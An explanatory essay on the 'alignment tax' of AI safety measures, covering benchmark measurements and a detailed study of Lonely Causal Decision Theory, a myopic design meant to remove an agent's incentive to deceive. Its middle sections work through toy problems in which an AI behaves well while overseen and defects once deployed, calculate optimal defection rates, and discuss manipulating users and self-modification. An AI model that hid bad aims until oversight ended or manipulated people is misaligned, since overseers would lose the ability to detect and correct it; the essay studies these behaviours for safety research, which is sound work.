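# The alignment tax, and whether restricted AI agents can still learn

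## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time that an aligned AI system requires compared with an unaligned alternative, along with any resulting loss in performance. Roughly, an aligned system does what the people who build and use it want, without harming others. Some writers call the tax a "safety tax". In a mild case, a chatbot scores a few points lower on a mathematics test after its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In a severe case from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, an agent whose safety rules forbid it to plan changes to itself may be unable to learn while it runs.

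The Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, has a wiki entry called *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and others, that describes two extremes. In the best case, aligning the system loses no performance, so there is no tax and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. In the worst case, aligning the system loses all its performance, and the only choices are an unaligned system or no benefit from AI at all. The contributors expect the truth to fall somewhere in between. The worst case is easier to reach than it sounds, since a system that never does anything is very safe. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls a "do nothing" proposal "equally unacceptable" because, although it has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, it doesn't help with anything either.

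The idea of an alignment tax began as a worry about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it means writing extra code, doing extra testing and sometimes using slower methods. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.) Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, discussed the tax in a 2019 talk, "Current work in AI alignment". The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularising the term.

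According to markovial's summary, Christiano also distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments pay it by accepting the extra burden and holding a system back until it is aligned, which is mostly a problem of will and coordination. Reducing the tax is a research problem, and most of the theory about restricted agents belongs to it. Researchers can either advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or make the existing kinds easier to align, until the tax is small enough that developers would choose the aligned version anyway.

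### The currencies of the tax

An alignment tax can be a loss of something other than money, and how much the loss hurts a developer depends on what its rivals are competing over. Hubinger judges any plan for safe AI on two criteria. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system does the work people want from advanced AI as well as rival systems do. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead.

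In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) divides competitiveness into performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much it costs to build and run) and date (how soon it can be built). Hubinger's training competitiveness roughly covers the cost of building plus the date. Kokotajlo separates the two because they can matter in different futures. If the first AI system past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually, across several decades, the date hardly matters, and the cheapest and most capable designs win.

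A single restriction can also impose a small tax in one setting and a crippling one in another. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that deliberately avoids having a big impact on the world. It might compete well enough in a gradually changing economy, but it would do badly as an adviser to world leaders in a long struggle for power, because such an adviser has to have an impact to be useful. Kokotajlo presents these judgements as quick takes, not forecasts, but the size of the tax still depends on the job as well as the restriction.

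Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, converts lost performance into computing power in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the aligned model needs T% more computing in use to recover the performance it lost, the tax is T%. The tax is 100% for a model that has to make two attempts at every question and keep the better one, and 30% for a model that has to make four attempts on a tenth of its questions. (Leike's essay gives 40% for the second case because it counts all four attempts as extra.) Leike separates this performance tax from the expense of developing the aligned model and from the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3.

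A developer may be able to bear even a very large alignment tax if it applies to a small expense. Leike imagines AI systems doing the safety research for each new generation of models, at 1% of what that generation costs to develop. A 1,000% tax would raise the research to 11% of the development cost, which a developer could accept. On the open market, where customers can switch to a competitor, Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how to instil good behaviour during the first stage of a model's training, includes both lost capability and difficulty of implementation in the safety tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing pipeline.

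### Agents, policies and payoffs

An agent is anything that observes and then acts, usually repeatedly, such as a chess program, a chatbot or a robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into its next action. A reward is a number that scores how well things went. The expected payoff of a policy is the total reward an agent following it would collect on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

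A program orders strawberries every evening for a small shop. A large order earns £100 if the next day is dry and loses £40 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. A small order earns £20 whatever the weather. The policy "always order large" has an expected payoff of half of 100 minus half of 40, which is £30 a day. "Always order small" gets £20. A policy that first reads a perfectly reliable forecast, then orders large for dry days and small for rainy ones, gets half of 100 plus half of 20, which is £60.

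During training, developers let the program practise on past or simulated days and adjust its policy towards whatever earned more reward. Runtime is when the shop uses the program. Developers often freeze the policy at that point, but the agent can still learn, because a fixed policy may take the agent's whole past into account. For example, the rule "Order what sold well on earlier Fridays" never changes, but it gives better orders after fifty Fridays than after two. A safety measure can therefore make the agent worse on its first day, or it can leave first-day performance unchanged but stop the agent from improving afterwards. A test on the day of release would not show whether the agent improves later.

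Most of the safety measures at issue are restrictions, which are limits that developers put on what an agent may do or consider, or on what earns it reward. Developers hope these restrictions will provide a safety guarantee, a proof under stated assumptions that the agent will not behave in some harmful way.

### Scores before and after

To measure a performance tax, researchers usually give a model the same test twice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as

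$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and Φ stands for the model's score on a set of general tests. The alignment tax is the score before safety training minus the score after it, so a positive tax means the score fell.

Researchers applied safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using example answers from a safety dataset. Its score on StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, its score fell from 64.33 to 57.30, a tax of 7.03 points. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, it fell from 73.50 to 72.00, a tax of 1.50. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it stayed at 34.18, so the tax was zero.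 The tax from the same training varied by test, so a single figure for a method's tax hides which abilities declined. A drop in points can also understate the loss. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model dropped only 2.54 points, but that was about three quarters of its starting score of 3.33.

The size of the tax depends heavily on the baseline, the first term of the formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the baseline as the score of a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. But their experiments start from "Instruct" models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The 7.03 points are therefore the loss from one further round of safety training. Measured against a pretrained model, the same final score on IFEval might well count as a gain, since a pretrained model has had little training in following instructions.

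Figures from *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 language models, show that the sign of the tax can depend on the baseline. On the most sensitive questions, mean accuracy was about 0.476 for base models, 0.637 for models after training on example answers, and 0.634 for models after a further stage that trains on people's preferences between answers. The models from the last stage therefore show a negative tax relative to base models, a gain of 0.158, but a small loss of 0.003 relative to the middle stage. Each figure is an average over the models at that stage, so the comparisons do not follow a single model through training. The study uses the term "safety tax" for a different measure, a gap in refusal rates between kinds of question.

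Another choice of baseline asks what the model would have become without the safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use two definitions. Overall, they compare the model's expected reward on reasoning problems before and after, and count only losses:

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\big(\mathcal{J}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}(\theta),\, 0\big)$$

where 𝒥 is the expected reward, θ₀ the original model and θ the aligned one. A model that improves pays nothing under this rule, and the tax can never be negative. For a single step of training, though, they compare the result with what a step of reasoning training alone would have given. Suppose a model starts at 60, reaches 63 with safety and reasoning training together, and would have reached 65 with reasoning training alone. By the overall rule its tax is zero. By the comparison with reasoning training alone, it is 2.

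The best baseline is probably the same model without safety training, if it is available. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) explain why in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, a comparison across languages. If an aligned model answers badly in Thai, safety training may be the cause, or the model may always have been weak in Thai. Only a comparison with the unaligned version, which would share any weakness the model already had, can separate the two explanations.

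### Whether a restriction must cost something

There is a simple argument that safety can never be better than free. Call the set of all possible policies A, the smaller set that a restriction permits S, and the expected payoff of a policy π V(π). Then

$$\max_{\pi \in S} V(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi)$$

The best policy in S is also in A, so the best policy in A is at least as good. If the shop forbids large orders, the strawberry program can make at most £20 a day instead of £60, so the restriction costs £40 a day.

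Some researchers make the loss part of the definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also a survey, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume the loss is unavoidable. The inequality is true, but it does not show that a loss is inevitable, because it concerns the best policies in each set and allows the two sides to be equal.

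Real training does not find the best policy. It makes many small adjustments and stops at something decent. The strawberry program might well settle on "always order large", at £30, and never learn to use the forecast. A rule that it must read the forecast before any large order takes options away, but could push it towards the policy that earns £60. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they let safety training change the Qwen model only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave its general abilities alone. Compared with ordinary safety training, this restricted version scored higher on IFEval (63.03 against 57.30) and MMLU (73.21 against 72.00), and a little lower on StrongReject (87.37 against 90.48). The experiment shows that training can do better with fewer options, but it does not show that safety restrictions leave ability unharmed, because its constraint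 was there to protect ability, not safety.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, goes further and argues that some alignment techniques make a system more capable than it would be without them. One commenter objected that the tax still cannot fall below zero, because they expected a model to be more capable still if its raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. Its authors replied that the gain in capability is part of how some techniques work, and that every major lab trains on human feedback because it so plainly improves the product. The two sides seem to be using different baselines. The tax cannot be negative when measured against the best system anyone could build with the same knowledge, but it can be when measured against the system the developer would otherwise have built. Another commenter pointed out that even if alignment research makes AI more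 useful on average, a safe system may still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

The inequality holds whatever V measures, but a benchmark score is only a proxy for what users value. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small aligned model to those of a base model more than a hundred times its size, a benefit that standard benchmarks do not capture well. Benchmarks can also understate the tax. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they miss much of the damage. When they used harmless questions that sound dangerous, the aligned models often answered, but with less practical detail than their unaligned counterparts. A mathematics test could show zero tax even if both effects were present.

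Finally, a restriction may remove only options that nobody wanted. If the strawberry program is forbidden to order from a supplier who never delivers, the best policy is still available, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the tax is zero. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives cars as an example. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful, and safety measures started to make the ride worse only later. Even when a restriction does remove the best policy, the next best may be nearly as good. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that an AI gains little by sacrificing things humans value, in which case the loss would matter only under extremely intense competition. The size of the loss depends on what the restriction forbids. Banning one bad supplier leaves almost every sensible plan available, but banning an agent from taking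 its own later decisions into account affects any plan that needs more than one step.

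## An agent that ignores its influence on other agents and on its future self

An agent following Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT) acts as if its present choice has no effect on any other decision, including its own later ones. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed LCDT in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They wanted an agent with no reason to deceive anyone, and accepted that it would be very bad at some ordinary tasks.

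They would have preferred to forbid only deception, but they knew of no adequate definition of it, and a list of banned tricks would miss any that a cleverer system invented. So they looked for a broader ban that would cover deception along with some harmless behaviour, and settled on myopia, which means ignoring some or all of the later consequences of an action when choosing it. The obvious form of myopia is a time limit on planning, but nobody knows where to set it, because a limit short enough to prevent deception may also make the agent too stupid to compete. LCDT has no time limit and instead ignores only the consequences that come about through somebody's decision. A lie works by changing what someone else does, so an agent that leaves this change out of its calculations sees no gain in lying.

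### Cutting the arrows

LCDT modifies causal decision theory (CDT). An agent following CDT picks the action that would cause the best results on average. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but the agent would not push the needle up to get a dry day, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw such choices as diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A decision node stands for a choice, a utility node for a payoff, and a structure node for anything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before choosing. The agent predicts what an action would cause by setting its decision node to that action and following the arrows forward to the payoff. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have an incentive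 to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its payoff. In one of their examples, a system chooses posts to show to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by manipulating the opinions. The system no longer has that incentive if it plans with a diagram that lacks either the arrow from posts to opinions or the arrow from opinions to clicks.

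An LCDT agent edits its diagram before every choice. It finds each path of arrows from its present decision to any other decision, whether a person's, another machine's or its own at a later time, and cuts the last arrow on the path. Each decision node that loses an arrow then needs a replacement for the missing influence. The agent fills the gap from a fixed prior, a guess made in advance about how likely it is to take each of its own actions, and works out what the other party would do on average if that guess were right:

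$$q(h) = \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\, P\big(h \mid \mathrm{do}(A = a')\big)$$

Here A is the agent's present decision, π₀ is the prior over it, do(A = a′) means setting the decision to a′, and h is something the other party might do. q(h) is the same whichever action the agent considers. Finally, the agent chooses the best action in the edited diagram, as CDT would.

Suppose a delivery robot is stuck at a closed door beside a porter, and earns £10 if the porter opens it. The porter does so 90% of the time if the robot asks and 10% of the time if it keeps silent. Under CDT, asking is worth £9 and silence £1, so the robot asks. Under LCDT with a prior of one half on asking, the porter opens the door with probability 0.5 whatever the robot does, so both actions are worth £5. With a prior of 80% on asking, both are worth £7.40. The two actions are worth the same under any prior, so if asking used a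 penny's worth of battery, the robot would keep silent. The cut that removes the robot's reason to lie also removes its reason to make a polite request, and Shimi and Hubinger concede that an LCDT agent cannot ask a person to open a door.

The prior does matter when a result depends on both the agent's direct actions and another decision. Shimi and Hubinger's example is a plan to build a paperclip factory. The agent can lay the foundations directly today, but their value depends on whether its later self will keep building. If the prior makes that likely, an LCDT agent may start a project that lasts for years, so it is myopic about agents rather than time. One commenter thought "myopia" was a misleading name for this, and Shimi suggested "selective myopia" instead.

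### Deception on paper

Shimi and Hubinger compared LCDT with CDT on a set of small problems. In the simplest, called Imitation, a person picks one of two actions with probabilities ¼ and ¾, and the agent earns 1 if it picks the same one. The agent does best by picking the more likely action, which earns ¾ on average. The agent's choice has no effect on the person, so LCDT has no causal link to cut and does as well as CDT.

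Iterated Imitation adds a temptation. There are n rounds, and in each of the first n − 1 the agent knows what the person will do and earns 1 for doing the same. A match in the last round pays 2n. In that round the person acts at random, unless the agent has got every earlier round wrong, in which case the person copies the agent. An agent that matches whenever it can expects

$$(n-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2n = 2n - 1$$

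An agent that fails on purpose until the last round scores nothing before it and then a certain 2n. CDT recommends these deliberate failures because they give the agent control over the person at the end. LCDT cuts the causal arrows from the early rounds to the person's last choice, so each failure appears only to lose a point, and the agent matches every time. This restriction lowers its total by one point, from 10 to 9 in a game of five rounds.

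The (N,M)-Deception problem is a model of an AI that behaves well until its developers stop watching. The agent passes N checkpoints in training, where an overseer is present, and then M in deployment, where there is none, and it cannot tell which checkpoint it has reached. At each one it cooperates or defects. Defecting in training earns 1, and the overseer stops the agent. Defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next checkpoint, if there is one. With one checkpoint of each kind, an agent that plans to defect with probability q every time expects

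$$q + 4(1-q)q = 5q - 4q^2$$

The agent's expected payoff is highest, at about 1.56, when it defects with probability q = 5/8. An agent that always defects gets 1. The 1/3 that the essay gives as the usual answer comes from the absent-minded driver, an older puzzle with different payoffs. With three training checkpoints instead of one, the best probability drops to 7/16, so a planner under closer supervision defects less often at each checkpoint.

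LCDT cuts the arrow from the agent's choice to the overseer. In the edited diagram, the agent's actions in training make no difference, while defecting in deployment still has a payoff of 4, so it always defects. The overseer catches it at the first training checkpoint. The agent gets a lower payoff than a patient planner would, which its developers want because its bad aims come to light before release. In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger said the purpose of LCDT is to produce an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers can then adjust the agent until it behaves well in training without worrying that the good behaviour is an act.

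Some of the problems also let the agent modify itself, through an earlier decision node that sets which algorithm it will run later. A CDT agent usually leaves the algorithm alone, because its later self will already choose what its earlier self would want. But if the change can also reach its internal model of the person it has to imitate, the agent rewrites the model into someone who always gives the same answer, which is easy to predict. LCDT removes the causal links from the self-modification node to later decisions, so no change looks better to the agent than any other. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an agent with no preference will do whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. The result depends partly on that assumption, because an agent that sees no benefit in changing itself also sees no harm in it. Other researchers have tried to make agents similarly indifferent to being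 switched off.

Weaker and stronger cuts did worse on these problems. When Shimi and Hubinger let the agent see its influence through one other decision before cutting, it went back to deception and self-modification. When they cut the arrows between all agents, including those between two other people, the agent could not follow a conversation, because in its model neither speaker affects the other. Another version replaced the prior with the assumption that everyone else will do whatever hurts the agent most. In some of the problems, this left the agent with no preference between its actions.

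### What the agent can still do

LCDT's alignment tax can be much larger than in the example of the robot at the door, and changing one node can take it from zero to a total loss of performance. In a problem called Approval-Direction, the agent picks an action and a person scores it. LCDT cuts the arrow from the agent's action to the person's decision, so the agent ranks all actions equally, even if it knows exactly which one the person wants. If a simple program computes the score instead, LCDT cuts no arrow and performance doesn't suffer. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Koen Holtman extended the point to agents that collect reward over many steps. When a person in the agent's surroundings hands out the reward, the agent rates a random policy as highly as any other. When a sensor does, LCDT may perform very well, and it also removes much of the incentive to manipulate bystanders.

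Shimi and Hubinger answer that an LCDT agent could still be competitive as a simulator, and propose that it imitate HCH, an imaginary process that Paul Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH*. The name is recursive, since the last H in "HCH" stands for HCH. Suppose someone asks a person whether a town should build a bridge. The person may put smaller questions, about the traffic or the cost, to a machine that answers exactly as the same person would. The person it imitates has such a machine too, and can split the question about cost into questions about steel and wages, and so on without end. No single copy needs to think for long, yet together they might work out far more than one person could. Christiano called HCH the best precise model available of a person's "enlightened judgment", and also "a pretty problematic model". Nobody can run an endless tree of copies. Practical versions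 of HCH can be no more capable than the machine doing the imitating, and Christiano did not know whether they would even match it.

An imitator gets its payoff by giving the answer HCH would give. In the diagram, HCH's answer and the agent's own answer each have an arrow directly to the payoff. The agent does not have to influence HCH, so LCDT cuts no arrow that the agent needs. The agent can use all its ability to predict HCH's answer, and it has no reason to make HCH easier to predict. If HCH is honest and wise, the agent's answers should be too. Hubinger expects HCH to be honest, but Shimi is less convinced.

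### The burnt kite

Holtman also pointed out that LCDT belongs to an older family of designs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that find the best action in a world model their designers have deliberately made different from the real world, then take that action in the real world. An LCDT agent does the same, using a false model in which nobody responds to it. Holtman's own designs mostly model the physical world accurately and misdescribe only the software running inside the agent, so their agents plan in a less peculiar world.

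Joe Collman, the most persistent critic in the discussion, asked what an LCDT agent should predict once its influence on other agents is cut from its model. Suppose a person is flying a kite, and the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. Before acting, the agent thinks the person may move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. It must give those three actions the same probabilities as before even if it burns the kite. Collman saw two ways to read this: either the agent concludes that burning the kite would do nothing, or it is almost certain that the kite is gone and also fairly confident that the person is still flying it. Because nearly everything an agent does changes somebody's options a little, an LCDT agent with consistent beliefs would conclude that it influences nothing.

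Holtman thought the prediction weird but workable. A causal model always gives some score for an action, and in this one the person mimes flying a kite that isn't there. The danger is that bad predictions lead to bad decisions. Collman added that the predictions depend on how someone draws the diagram. It could make the kite's existence depend on whether the agent burns it, or on whether the person is able to fly it. Both diagrams describe the same real situation, but after the cut the kite is gone in the first and still there in the second. Collman suggested routing every consequence of an action through a node for the options it leaves other people, and cutting there. That would remove the contradiction, but the agent would then expect most of its actions to have hardly any effect.

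Hubinger accepted the incoherence. He argued that it appears only when the agent makes a decision, because the agent learns separately, from an accurate model, and he asked what harm it would do. Collman replied that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space. In its edited diagram, deleting itself doesn't change what its future self does, so the extra space looks like pure gain. More generally, an LCDT agent will accept any amount of damage that comes through its effects on agents, including its future self, in return for a tiny benefit that comes some other way. Hubinger answered that LCDT only has to prevent deception, and that an agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training, where developers could see and correct the behavior.

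Collman agreed that the deception would disappear, but doubted that the corrections would ever end, because an agent with this blind spot would behave unacceptably with almost any goal in almost any setting where its side effects could hurt people. In another of Collman's examples, a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind the buttons. LCDT allows this because the agent changes what the person's choice does without changing the choice itself. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, and Collman agreed that it would not go out of its way to do so.

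These replies leave imitation as the main use for LCDT. An agent that wants to match HCH won't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't. But Collman objected to imitation too. A simulation good enough to answer every question as a person would behaves like a person, so any sensible test for agents should count it as one. The LCDT agent will then assume that its adjustments have no effect through that part of its own simulation, and will misjudge them. Hubinger called this a real concern. An LCDT agent would try to simulate people using only parts that are not agents, which might well be safer, but he conceded that doing so efficiently might be impossible. He hoped that better mathematics for breaking a decision into smaller computations would help. This is the most serious of the three objections, because it applies to the task that was supposed to make LCDT competitive.

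### Which parts of the world are agents

LCDT also depends on a diagram in which someone has labelled the decisions. If the agent models a person as a mass of neurons, with no node marked as a decision, LCDT has no link to cut and the agent can still deceive that person. As one commenter put it, the agent could reason that it can never influence an agent, but that it has found some inputs to a biological neural network that get it what it wants. It could also treat its future self as a set of logic gates. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a model trained on human writing would pick up the concept of an agent for itself, or that it could learn to apply the label as people do, since people tend to apply it too widely. Labelling too many things as agents is safer than labelling too few, but with each extra label the agent ignores more of its real influence.

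*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the odds and the mouse has a chance to find out, it starts heading left, so it is an agent. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it stays where it is if somebody widens the pipe.

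The test is awkward to apply to AI systems because a trained policy generally stops adapting once developers freeze it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. An LCDT agent that used this test to label agents would be free to manipulate a frozen chatbot. If its own policy were frozen, its later choices might also lose the agent label, which would remove the restriction on influencing its future self. Kenton and colleagues say that the analysis should often include the process that created a system. This would restore the label, but a thermostat considered together with its designers would then also count as an agent.

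There may be no neutral way to decide which systems are agents. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer depends on prior choices about where a system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, and holds that only the highest class can contain agents. If that condition is sound, designers could safely leave anything in the two lower classes unlabelled, but they would still have to decide what to do about systems in the highest class.

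Another approach is for designers to list what they want protected, so that they don't have to define an agent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs are. Their agent ignores any benefit that reaches it through a delicate part. In a toy example, the agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to barge them into the river to get through. An ordinary agent does so and gets 10. The restricted agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path and gets 1. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because its model includes changes that it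 did not plan. Measured by the reward the designers wrote, the restriction loses nine tenths of what the agent could have earned. If the same behaviour were scored with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the reward probably should include, the ordinary agent would get −1 and the restricted one would still get 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the restriction in a simulated service that recommends articles, treating the users' tastes as the delicate part. The restriction added less than 15% to training time and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and the users' tastes drifted less than under ordinary training. Their tastes still drifted because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, and even random recommendations had some effect. Taking away an agent's reason to influence people does not stop it from influencing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely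 on such a method for safety only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. LCDT needs the same condition, since it does not stop an agent from burning a kite.

Labelling is also why Hubinger, a few months after proposing LCDT, no longer expected it to be the answer. Writing as evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he called it a "proof of concept" that a system could imitate HCH and do nothing else. But he doubted that the final solution would look much like LCDT, because having to specify what an agent is complicates the design. He expected something simpler, an optimiser whose goal concerns only its own next output and not what that output causes.

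Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine whose plans succeed at changing the distant future must have reasoned about the distant future somewhere, however short-sighted its parts are. John Wentworth suggested that Hubinger had only moved the far-sighted reasoning into HCH, which would then be either dangerous or too weak. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but agreed that it was probably too weak for the most ambitious tasks, which would need a more powerful target for the imitator. Another commenter, dxu, pointed out that a faithful imitation of something deceptive will deceive. Hubinger agreed and said the solution was to avoid imitating such things. On that view, a myopic imitator adds no deception of its own, but it can be only as honest as what its developers choose for it to imitate.

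## Why that agent may not learn while it is running

An agent that imitates HCH needs a good model of what HCH would answer. In a follow-up essay, a researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring asked where that model would come from. If someone supplies a finished model, LCDT just repeats the model's output, and the safety problem moves to whatever process produced the model. If the agent has to build the model itself, it has to learn, and learning on purpose means acting now so that its later self knows more and chooses differently. That is a kind of self-modification. An LCDT agent never counts a change in its later decisions as a reason to act, so it cannot plan to learn.

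The mentee also thought that the case for LCDT conflated a decision rule with a machine that uses it. The rule is a small computation that takes a finished diagram, a list of possible actions, the payoffs and the labels that mark agents, and returns an action. The machine also includes whatever draws the diagram, attaches the labels and keeps both up to date. Shimi and Hubinger's argument against deception covers the rule, but most of the machine's ability would come from the learner around it, which nobody has shown to be myopic. Suppose a delivery robot picks its routes by LCDT, using a map from a separate program that decides which streets to survey. If that program plans ahead to get an accurate map, it might gain by misleading a guard who would otherwise keep it out of a street, even though the robot would still choose its routes by LCDT.

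Understanding all this would not help the agent. In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger explained that an LCDT agent should know that its actions influence other decisions, but not care. The mentee also read the rule as describing what the agent wants, which is reward that does not reach it through an agent. So an LCDT agent may know that an experiment would improve its later choices and still give the experiment no credit for that improvement.

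### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before a later choice. If o is what the agent might observe, b its later choice and r(b) the payoff from that choice, the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_b \mathbb{E}[r(b)\mid o]\Big] - \max_b \mathbb{E}[r(b)]$$

The first term is the expected payoff of an agent that looks before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff of an agent that chooses without looking. The difference is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it saw. It is positive only if some possible observation would change the agent's choice. The weather forecast raised the strawberry program's expected payoff from £30 to £60 a day, so it was worth £30 a day. All of that gain came from ordering less on rainy days.

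Now suppose that reading the forecast and placing the order are two separate decisions, and that the program follows LCDT. When it considers whether to read, it cuts the arrow from the forecast to the order and gives the order a fixed probability distribution q(b). The later payoff it expects from reading is then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_b q(b)\,\mathbb{E}[r(b)\mid o]\Big] = \sum_b q(b)\,\mathbb{E}[r(b)]$$

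If the program thinks its later self is equally likely to order large or small, it expects £25 whether or not it reads the forecast. A different q would change that amount, but it would still be the same either way, so the program would pay nothing for the forecast. Information has value only through its effect on later choices, and LCDT makes the program assume that reading the forecast cannot affect those choices.

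### Ten rounds with an untried option

A made-up example illustrates the size of the loss. In each of ten rounds, an agent picks one of two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The unknown option has a 0.4 chance of being good. If it is good, it gives a reward of 1 every time, and otherwise it always gives 0. A single try is enough to find out whether it is good.

An ordinary planner tries the unknown option in the first round, then stays with whichever option is better. Its expected total is

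$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0 + 9 \times 0.5) = 6.7$$

Staying with the known option throughout would give a total of 5. Trying the other option in the first round lowers the expected result for that round by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, but raises the expected total over the other nine rounds by 1.8.

The LCDT agent counts the loss of 0.1 but not the gain of 1.8. If its prior gives it an even chance of trying the unknown option now, and it expects to return to that option only after a success, it predicts that its later self will choose the unknown option a fifth of the time. In its edited diagram, that is worth 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 a round, or 4.32 over nine rounds. It adds the same 4.32 to both of its present options, so trying comes to 4.72 and not trying to 4.82. Other priors change both totals but leave the gap at 0.1. The agent therefore takes the known option, faces the same comparison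 in each later round, and finishes with 5, never having tried the unknown option.

The gap widens with time. Over n rounds the planner expects 0.7n − 0.3 and the LCDT agent 0.5n, so the loss is 1.7 after ten rounds and 19.7 after a hundred. In the ten-round game, the planner tries the unknown option if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being good, while the LCDT agent tries it only if that chance is better than even.

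If somebody shows both agents the unknown option's result for free after the first round, the loss disappears. The LCDT agent takes the known option once, sees the result, and switches if it should. It expects

$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 6.8$$

which is as much as the planner can get. The restriction therefore leaves passive learning alone. The agent uses whatever it happens to find out, but it never goes looking.

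### Leaving the learning to something else

Hubinger answered as he had about the burnt kite, that an LCDT agent learns separately from its decisions and so can keep improving its model of the world. This is true, and it explains why the agent gets 6.8 when it is given the result. But when it isn't given the result, even a perfect learning process has nothing to learn from, because the agent's decisions determine which results it sees. Hubinger's answer works best for imitation, the use he had in mind, if developers can supply plenty of examples to copy.

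The mentee considered letting the agent search for good algorithms while it runs, without modelling itself. In the ten-round game, such a search would soon find the program "try the unknown option once, then keep the better one", which scores 6.7. But after the first round, that program makes the other nine choices without LCDT. If designers label the running program as an agent, LCDT cuts the arrow to its choices, and the search has no basis for choosing a clever program over a stupid one. If they don't, the program can plan any distance ahead and deceive people. The mentee worried that the search would turn up programs with goals of their own. One idea was to restrict the search to programs that also follow LCDT, but the mentee did not expect that kind of recursion to save the proposal.

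The mentee preferred to leave all learning to the training process and postpone the question of whether the resulting agent could compete. During training, the model doesn't choose to learn, just as a two-year-old doesn't choose how to rewire its brain. Training works well for facts that stay the same after release. If the unknown option is the same in training and in use, the training process can try it a thousand times, and the finished agent will already know whether to take it. But if every customer brings a new unknown option, training can teach the agent only that such options are good 40% of the time. The agent will then compare 0.4 with 0.5 for each customer and never try the unknown option.

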